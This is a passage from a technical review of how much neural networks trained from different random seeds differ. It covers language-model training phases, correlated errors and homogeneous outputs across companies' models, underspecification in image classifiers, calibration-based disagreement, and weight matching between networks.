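| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | The overall frequency of each token, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Predictions that begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Predictions that make more use of distant context |

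The first three phases took up only 1.4 per cent of training. The models' loss fell almost continuously, so in the third phase they got better at predicting text while growing less alike. This is possible because the loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. Suppose two models both give the correct token a probability of 0.2 and two wrong tokens 0.4 each. Later, both give the correct token 0.5, but one gives the two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Each model's loss has fallen from 1.61 to 0.69, while the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.42.

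Fehlauer and colleagues based their descriptions of the early phases on comparisons of the models' output with a uniform distribution and with token frequencies. The output was close to the uniform distribution at first, and then to the token frequencies. A text collection has only one set of token frequencies, which plausibly explains why the runs agree at step 256. The third phase began as the output moved away from those frequencies, which suggests that each run at first uses context in its own way.

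The cause of the fourth phase is less certain. It began as the models got better at using distant context, which Fehlauer and colleagues measured by how much easier a text's 500th token was to predict from the preceding 400 tokens than from the preceding 50. Earlier research links this ability to induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training. Their evidence is the timing, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also changed at about that time. According to van der Wal and colleagues, it peaks around step 2,000 and then declines, and smaller steps might be enough to make the runs settle. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the early rise in the learning rate may have affected their results.

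Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest barely reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had been before training, which was not very far, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. One of the five runs with 410 million weights had gone wrong during training. It was in four of the ten pairs, so normal runs of that size may converge more than the average shows.

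Agreement also depended on the kind of word. Models with different seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Two models could therefore use nearly the same grammar but name different people or objects.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A second family of models, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but the first two phases could not be observed because there were no early checkpoints.

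### Stable accuracy, moderate agreement

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language model training is largely stable, and this is right for accuracy. Models of the same size scored about the same on most tests, whatever their seed. The exceptions were two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. The weight statistics of these two runs began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. However, the final score could be predicted reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a bad run would save little computing time.

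Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. On multiple-choice science questions, chance-corrected agreement with the first seed peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 for the rest of training. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the peak came from all the models choosing the same wrong default answers before they had learned much. Their version of the score estimates chance agreement from how often each model picks each option, not from its accuracy, so shared correct answers can raise it. A score of 0.5 may therefore overstate how alike the models' mistakes are.

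The scale that Kishino and colleagues built for Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the effect of the seed look small beside other changes:

| Comparison | Typical divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One model at points 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds, 410 million weights | About 0.1 |
| Different sizes in the Pythia family | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
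| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Kishino and colleagues excluded the two faulty runs, so their figure for divergence between seeds applies only to training that goes well. Models that diverge this little can still agree only moderately on test questions, because the top two options may be nearly tied.

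Evidence from other models is less complete, and most of it compares scores rather than answers. *PolyPythias* mentions ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, but the checkpoints are not public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. Their scores on a separate grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when they were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. An average over many tests can hide such differences, because a seed that does badly on one test may do well on another.

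Indirect evidence also suggests that the predictions differ. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across seeds, yet averaging several models' predictions still lowered the loss, as in translation ensembles. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the text gave most of this benefit, and changing the order helped slightly more. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites research showing that language models can keep recognisable traces of their training seed.

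### Equal on one test, far apart on another

The best-known example of hidden differences between seeds comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Some models had learned something about sentence structure, while others relied on shared words, a shortcut that works well on the standard test.

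*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that all 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights. Only the newly added output layer and the order of the examples varied. These runs were less independent than the Pythia runs, yet they still learned different rules. The paper also cites a finding that the models with the shortcut and those without it lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space, so they are distinct solutions rather than noisy versions of one.

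Later work shows that the differences between seeds depend on the model and the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For the smaller model, most of the apparent difference between seeds came from which examples happened to be in the test. This is consistent with the results of McCoy and colleagues, whose models also looked nearly equal until the type of sentence changed.

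### Mistakes shared across companies

On Kishino and colleagues' scale, two randomly chosen language models are about twenty times as far apart as two seeds of one small model. They still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

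| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong options are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how closely the models are related, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70 per cent of wrong answers went to one option and 15 per cent to each of two others, two models with nothing else in common would give the same answer to 53.5 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Comparing the models with people who got the same questions wrong would show how much of the 60 per cent comes from the questions.

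Tempting wrong answers do not easily explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when both models got a question wrong, pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. On Helm, sharing a company added only about 2 points, whereas a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies.

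Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own chance-corrected score. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The score also rises when models become more confident, which might have produced part of the trend, but Kim and colleagues found the same trend using only the models' chosen answers. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

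Better models might agree more because the questions they still get wrong are unusually hard or misleading. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much. Errors in the answer key could also add to the agreement, because two good models that both give the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues saw similar patterns when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. They simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the model's top-ranked quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each employer had ranked applicants independently at random. Part of this difference arises because some employers will have picked the same model. Some agreement between models is also desirable,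 because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But when one model underrates an applicant, another will often do the same.

### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice tests push models towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used 100 requests with no single right answer, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models and turned every response into an embedding, so that responses with similar content would lie close together.

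The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Some responses shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

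Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison by scoring the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request in the same general style. This does not explain all of it, because 61 per cent of the original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

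Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of time metaphors, built around a river and a weaver. For their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The models seem to agree even more than the two groups implied, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human responses, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually uniform or are following a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

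*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) is one of two other studies that include people. It compares 23 models in 13 languages with human writers. The average similarity was 0.857 between repeated responses from one model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. Switching models therefore gives more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person.

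*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using embeddings. Each model usually answered each of the 96 requests, such as to name a tree, eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees. Among condiments, 91 per cent of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

Psychologists have long recorded the first example that people give for such categories. Only 31 per cent of people named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Repeated answers from one model could inflate such figures, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then received 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's.

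The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the people were American students in about 2004 who had to list as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have varied more. The models varied more than the people in one case, when asked for a country. Two thirds of the people named their own, the United States, while the models mostly spread their answers over other countries.

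*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that embeddings can also miss some of the similarity that people notice between responses, particularly in the form of the text. The study therefore compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests using 25 measures. Models from different companies may appear more or less similar depending on whether researchers compare probabilities, wording, ideas or chosen answers.

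### Why companies' models resemble one another

Learning the truth is enough to explain why two models agree on a question they both get right, but not why they choose the same wrong option or name the same tree when hundreds of answers are correct. The other explanations are shared web text, training on one another's output, and similar instruction or preference training.

Companies usually begin with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They then train it on example requests and responses, which is called instruction tuning. After that they may use preference training, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer or scoring systems rate highly. Comparing models after each step helps show where their similarity comes from.

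Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested three base models, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, which come from different developers. They gave each one the opening of a helpful assistant's reply and let it complete a metaphor:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
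| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

Even before instruction tuning, the models most often used the same image for doubt and language. Their completions varied more without the assistant's opening, so the form of the prompt helps to bring out this shared tendency.

In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The model then favoured one image for four of the five topics tested, although none of those images appeared in the 30 metaphors. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and still described time as a river in 48 per cent of its metaphors. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when they added five to seven copies of the example. A single example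 was enough to strengthen an image the model already favoured.

Parikh's results fit this account. For one version of OLMo, the share of answers that matched the most common choice of the 105 models rose from 23 per cent in the base model to 54 per cent after instruction tuning. It was 58 per cent after preference training and 57 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Part of the rise after instruction tuning came from the model learning to answer requests at all. When Parikh examined the model's probabilities over a short list of common answers, the base model already ranked the most common choice first in 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance, and instruction tuning did not change that share.

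Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least in the open models where researchers can inspect each step. Shared training text is a more plausible cause, but models do not just choose the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If the models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the most common choice would have made up an average of 12 per cent of answers instead of 63.

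Later training can still create or remove similarities. When Parikh asked the 105 models for any word at all, 46 per cent of their answers were "serendipity". The OLMo base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14 per cent. By contrast, two DeepSeek models that share a base differed in their most common answer in 40 of the 96 categories.

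Jiang and colleagues list training on other models' output as a possible cause of similarity, but it is the hardest cause to test because companies keep most of their data secret. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement that close is hard to explain by similar web text alone, but it could come from several kinds of undisclosed link. Comparing base models can't rule out training on other models' output either, because the web text they learn from may include chatbot output.

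A cleaner experiment would train several base models on separate collections of text written before chatbots were common, then give them the same instruction tuning. If the models still agreed on shadows and bridges, that would rule out copied output and shared documents as the reason. The preference would have to come from patterns that recur throughout human writing or from the training method.

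## Classifiers with equal accuracy and different predictions

Researchers can compare two image classifiers' predictions on each picture without having to account for differences in wording. Small classifiers also need so little compute that researchers can train them thousands of times. Much of the detailed evidence on the effect of a new random seed therefore comes from two collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, with tiny images in ten classes.

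### Separate starts, separate functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked why ensembles work well even when their members differ only in their random start. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent, and measured the share of test images to which two networks gave different labels. Copies of one network saved at different points in its training mostly agreed. Fully trained networks from different starts disagreed far more, and the rate of disagreement was about the same for every pair.

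Less accurate networks can disagree on more images, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate. Identical networks score 0. Two networks with 90 per cent accuracy on ten classes and unrelated mistakes would disagree on 18.9 per cent of images, which gives a score of 1.89. The separately trained networks scored below the level expected for unrelated mistakes, so they shared some of their mistakes.

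Fort and colleagues altered a trained network by moving its weights in random directions or switching off some of its neurons, but no altered copy was both as accurate as a new training run and as different from the original. When they showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 for copies saved during a single run.

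In these experiments, the initial weights contributed more variety than the order of the training images. Later work suggests that the source of the randomness matters less than how training amplifies it. Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting weights can alter as many predictions as a new seed, although this depended on how long the networks trained. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbed networks slightly during training and found that earlier and larger disturbances led to less similar networks.

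*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which several similarly accurate models do not all make the same prediction. Ambiguity reached about 50 per cent for image classifiers and was similar whichever random factor was varied. An input counts as ambiguous even if only one model differs from the rest, so ambiguity can be far higher than the disagreement between a typical pair of models.

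*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that separately trained networks disagreed substantially even when classifying handwritten digits, one of the easiest image tasks. It compared them with a method that uses fewer computing resources, in which four networks share most of their weights. Those four networks gave almost identical predictions on both ordinary digits and unfamiliar images.

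### Underspecification

Equally accurate networks can differ much more when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different functions that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so that arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it returns.

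A classifier can also fail on new data because its training data contained a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so we would expect every run to learn them and fail in the same way without them. If identically trained networks fail in different ways, several rules must have fit the training data.

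To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with 50 seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network called BiT 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The standard deviation of accuracy on the ImageNet test was only about 0.1 percentage points for both. They then tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The last column applies the chance correction to the published averages, assuming that all wrong labels are equally likely:

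| Network and test | Accuracy | Disagreement between pairs | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 0.45 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 0.75 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 0.65 |

Disagreement roughly tripled for ResNet-50 and quadrupled for BiT. Lower accuracy explains much of the rise, but the corrected scores also fell, so the networks really were less alike on the unusual photographs. The choice of objects also contributed, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet classes, and the ResNet-50 networks already disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs of those classes.

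Some kinds of image damage also made the networks differ in accuracy. On heavily pixelated ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 networks averaged 19.7 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times the standard deviation on clear photographs. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between accuracy on clear and damaged images, so choosing the network that scored best on clear images would not have helped to find one that did well on damaged images.

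D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with medical images. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random initial weights at that stage. Performance varied more between networks on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital with the new camera could get noticeably different results depending on the random seed.

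The prediction for a patient can also depend on the seed when the equipment is familiar. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studied medical classifiers of similar accuracy and found this for some patients. The models disagreed mainly on particular cases. On many others they all gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong.

### A shared order of learning

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, emphasise the similarities between separate runs. They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and recorded, at each stage, how many of them labelled each image correctly. For most images, either nearly all the networks were correct or almost none were. If the networks had learned independently, the share that were correct would have been close to the average accuracy for most images. As training went on, images that almost no networks had labelled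 correctly came to be labelled correctly by nearly all of them, and networks rarely mislabelled an image once they had learned it.

The order in which networks learned images hardly changed when Hacohen and colleagues trained groups of them on separate random portions of the data. The order was also similar across architectures. Stronger networks first learned the images that weaker networks could learn, then learned harder images.

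The shared order in which networks learn images seems to depend on both the type of model and regularities in real data. Hacohen and colleagues found that AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the images in a quite different order, which suggests that not every learning method starts with the most typical images. Gradient descent doesn't always produce the shared order either. The order disappeared when the researchers assigned the training labels at random, and also when they used artificial images designed for the test, even though networks learned to classify those images.

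These results seem to conflict with those of Fort and colleagues because the two groups used different reference points. Fort and colleagues measured how far separate runs are from being identical, and Hacohen and colleagues measured how far they are from being independent. The ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues fall between identical and independent. They disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs, while independent networks of the same accuracy would disagree on about 42 per cent. Hacohen and colleagues say their own networks classify images in almost the same way. That is fair for the typical image, but the ResNet-50 networks' disagreement on about one image in six is substantial.

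They also found that agreement was highest on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fell as the test images became less natural or less like the training data. It was lowest on random pixels, though still higher than if the networks had assigned labels at random. The results on ObjectNet fit this pattern.

### Lucky seeds

Two runs can have slightly different test scores without either network being better. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

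The luck comes from individual images that some runs get right and others get wrong. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs correctly labelled one test image and 60.7 per cent correctly labelled another. If the two results were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would have labelled both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83 per cent.

If a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, and mistakes on different images are independent in this way, then the variance of accuracy on n test images is

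(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. After allowing for the limited number of test images, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points.

Networks with such similar accuracy still make many different mistakes. The term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is the probability that one run gets image i right and another gets it wrong. A standard deviation of 0.145 points means that these terms add up to about 210. A typical run gets about 560 of the 10,000 images wrong, so two runs share about 350 mistakes and each makes about 210 of its own. Their error consistency is about 0.6. The separate mistakes largely cancel out in the totals, so two runs that differ on about 420 images typically end up only about 20 correct answers apart.

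Accuracy does not determine how much runs vary. Jordan lowered accuracy to about 87.5 per cent either by removing 80 per cent of the training images or by keeping them all but stopping data augmentation, which adds altered copies such as mirror images. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images. Combining many networks' predictions raised accuracy to 91.2 per cent without augmentation, compared with 89.8 per cent with fewer images. Jordan did not find out why, but the altered copies may rule out some of the functions that would otherwise fit the original images.

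Distribution shift, where test data come from a different source than the training data, is an exception to Jordan's main finding. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. D'Amour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the spread of accuracies with the spread expected if mistakes fell randomly among the networks. For ResNet-50, the spread was consistent with chance on ImageNet but larger than chance would easily explain on ObjectNet. Some seeds therefore produce better networks for unfamiliar images, though accuracy on the ordinary test set does not reliably identify them.

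### Why disagreement is often close to error

If two classifiers are each wrong on a third of the images, they could disagree on any share from none to two thirds. In practice, the figure is often close to a third. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of four ways:

| What differed between runs | Average error | Average disagreement |
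|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Networks trained on the same images disagreed almost as much as networks that had no training images in common. Results were similar for other datasets and network designs.

Jiang and colleagues explain this through calibration. Suppose we train many networks and treat the share that choose a label as the probability of that label. The group is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the labels are correct. For example, among all the images that 90 per cent of the networks label A, A should be correct 90 per cent of the time.

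If each run labels an image A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, two randomly chosen runs disagree when one predicts A and the other predicts B. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

The error rate depends on the true labels. Calibration means that 90 of the images are really A, and 10 per cent of runs get each of those wrong. The other ten images are really B, and 90 per cent of runs get each of those wrong. The average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is again 18 per cent.

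If a share q of runs predicts A, disagreement and error are both 2q(1 − q). With more than two labels, both are 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Since disagreement and error match in every group of images with the same shares, they also match for the test set as a whole, but not for individual images. In the example, disagreement is 18 per cent on every image, while the error is 10 per cent on 90 of them and 90 per cent on the other ten.

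Calibration makes the correct labels statistically similar to the output of another run, so a run disagrees with another run as often as it disagrees with the correct labels. Jordan used this equality to derive a formula for the variance of test accuracy in two-class tasks. If εᵢ is the fraction of runs that misclassify test example i, the equality makes the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) half the average number of mistakes. If true accuracy does not vary between runs, the variance is therefore the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. Jordan grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into 511 two-class tasks, and the formula predicted the variation in accuracy very closely.

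The equality between disagreement and error fails if the runs agree more often than their accuracy justifies. Suppose that 90 per cent of runs still predict A on each of the 100 images, but only 80 of the images are A. Disagreement remains at 18 per cent, while the error rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26 per cent. Among the ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues, for example, ResNet-50 had an error of 24.1 per cent but a disagreement of only 16.0 per cent, and BiT had an error of 13.8 per cent and a disagreement of 6.4 per cent. Some of the gap could come from incorrect labels in the test set, which would count as shared mistakes even if all the networks were right.

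Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct labels, so the result might make it possible to estimate a network's error rate on new, unlabeled data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking whether the runs are calibrated on the new data does require labels, which are enough to calculate the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

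We could avoid it by assuming that runs calibrated on familiar data stay calibrated on new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even within the ordinary test set, and was worse still when they added images from another source. Error estimates based on disagreement are therefore least reliable on the data where the networks are most likely to be wrong.

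Kirsch and Gal object mainly to the explanation and its practical use. In the same experiments, error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, which they say the calibration measures do not explain. Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held approximately for many combinations of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but failed for some, such as when pretrained networks learned from photographs and had to classify sketches.

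### When runs nearly coincide

Training on photographs does not always produce models with different predictions. Jordan also trained a linear model, with a penalty on large weights, on the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the neural networks. Its loss has only one minimum, so every run should reach essentially the same solution, and the standard deviation of accuracy was below 0.01 points.

Neural networks that share most of their weights can also make similar predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for an existing network, to predict brain activity. Adapters from 15 seeds had almost unrelated weights, yet the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. The seed-specific part of a prediction was about a tenth of the prediction's size and had no measurable relationship to the brain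 data. Averaging over more seeds soon stopped improving accuracy, but adding a model with a different underlying network still improved it.

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from scratch, each with about 500,000 weights, to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in which x and y are fractions, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The networks received 128 numbers per curve, which come from counting the curve's solutions in arithmetic modulo different primes.

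Pairs of the 50 networks agreed on 99.2 per cent of test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8 per cent. Their weights, however, were far apart. When Konda moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's, accuracy along the way fell to between 11 and 82 per cent, depending on the pair. Konda did not line up the neurons first, so these drops may only reflect equivalent neurons being in different positions.

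Konda concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function, with small independent errors. The agreement figures alone support this less than they seem to, because the networks were right on about 99.1 per cent of curves, so any two would agree on at least 98.2 per cent even if they had no mistakes in common. Chance-corrected agreement is about 0.55, slightly lower than for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On a test set of about 12,500 curves, two networks would each make about 110 mistakes and share about 60 of them. The disagreement rate of 0.8 per cent is also close to the error rate of 0.9 per cent, as Jiang and colleagues would predict for calibrated runs.

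Stronger evidence comes from what the networks learned. Mathematicians already had a rule of thumb for this problem, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

S = (1 / log B) × the sum of aₚ × (log p) / p over primes p below B

where aₚ is p + 1 minus the number of solutions modulo p. (The sum leaves out a few exceptional primes for each curve.) For large B, S should be close to ½ for curves of rank 0 and −½ for curves of rank 1. Konda examined the network whose predictions were most typical of the 50 and found that its most informative neuron weighted the primes almost exactly as this formula does, with a correlation of 0.95. In all 50 networks, the first layer gave more attention to numbers at prime positions than to the rest. The detailed match with the formula comes from one network, so the evidence that the others use the same rule is less direct.

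The rule is a major reason this task differs from recognising photographs. The numbers at non-prime positions add no information because they can be calculated from those at prime positions. For example, before rescaling, the sixth number is the second multiplied by the third. A network therefore has few useful alternatives to combining the numbers at prime positions, and some ways of weighting them are better than others. In a photograph of a cow, by contrast, a network can use the cow's shape, its texture or the grass behind it. If all three usually occur together in the training images, networks that rely on different clues can be equally accurate.

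The labels are also more definite than those of photographs, which may show two objects or be too blurred to identify. A curve's rank is a mathematical fact, and the 128 numbers determine it almost completely, so there are few borderline cases where small differences between networks could change the answer.

The test curves were also unusually close to the training data. For 60.4 per cent of them, the training set contained a related curve with exactly the same numbers and rank. The typical network had not simply memorised the answers, because it was still 98.9 per cent accurate on the other curves. But its error rate was higher on those curves (1.1 per cent) than on the duplicates (0.3 per cent), so networks could disagree on them more often than the overall average suggests.

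Konda used only curves whose conductor, a measure of the curve's complexity, was at most 10,000. D'Amour and colleagues found their largest differences on images unlike those used in training. The equivalent test would be to run the 50 networks on curves with much larger conductors, or on lists of numbers that belong to no curve.

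## Whether similar behaviour means similar weights and features

Networks that agree on almost every input can still have very different weights, as Konda's 50 elliptic-curve classifiers did. Some of the difference may be only in the order of the neurons, which can change without affecting the network's function. Researchers therefore have to match up the neurons before they can tell whether anything else differs.

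### Matching neurons and averaging weights

One way to compare the weights of two networks is to blend them, moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other as Konda did, and track the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the highest rise above the average loss of the two originals:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 (network A) to 1 (network B). If the barrier is zero, no blend is worse than the networks it came from.

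Neuron order alone can create a barrier. For example, averaging the two-neuron network with its swapped copy gives a network that outputs 0 for every negative x, whereas both originals output −5x. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, for most pairs of networks trained by gradient descent, some reordering of one network's neurons would remove the barrier.

Nobody can try every order of the neurons, since ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three faster methods. Activation matching runs both networks on the same training images and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights, reordering one layer at a time until nothing changes. It needs no images and takes seconds. The third and slowest method searches directly for the order that gives the averaged network the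 lowest loss.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNets but not for networks of ordinary width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect wider networks would do better on ImageNet too.

These failures don't refute the conjecture, because the methods may have missed a suitable order. But Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed low-loss solutions that no reordering can connect. The conjecture therefore can't be true of every good set of weights, and if it is true of trained networks, it must be because of which solutions gradient descent reaches. Ainsworth and colleagues also found no barrier-free connections early in training, but these appeared gradually as training went on.

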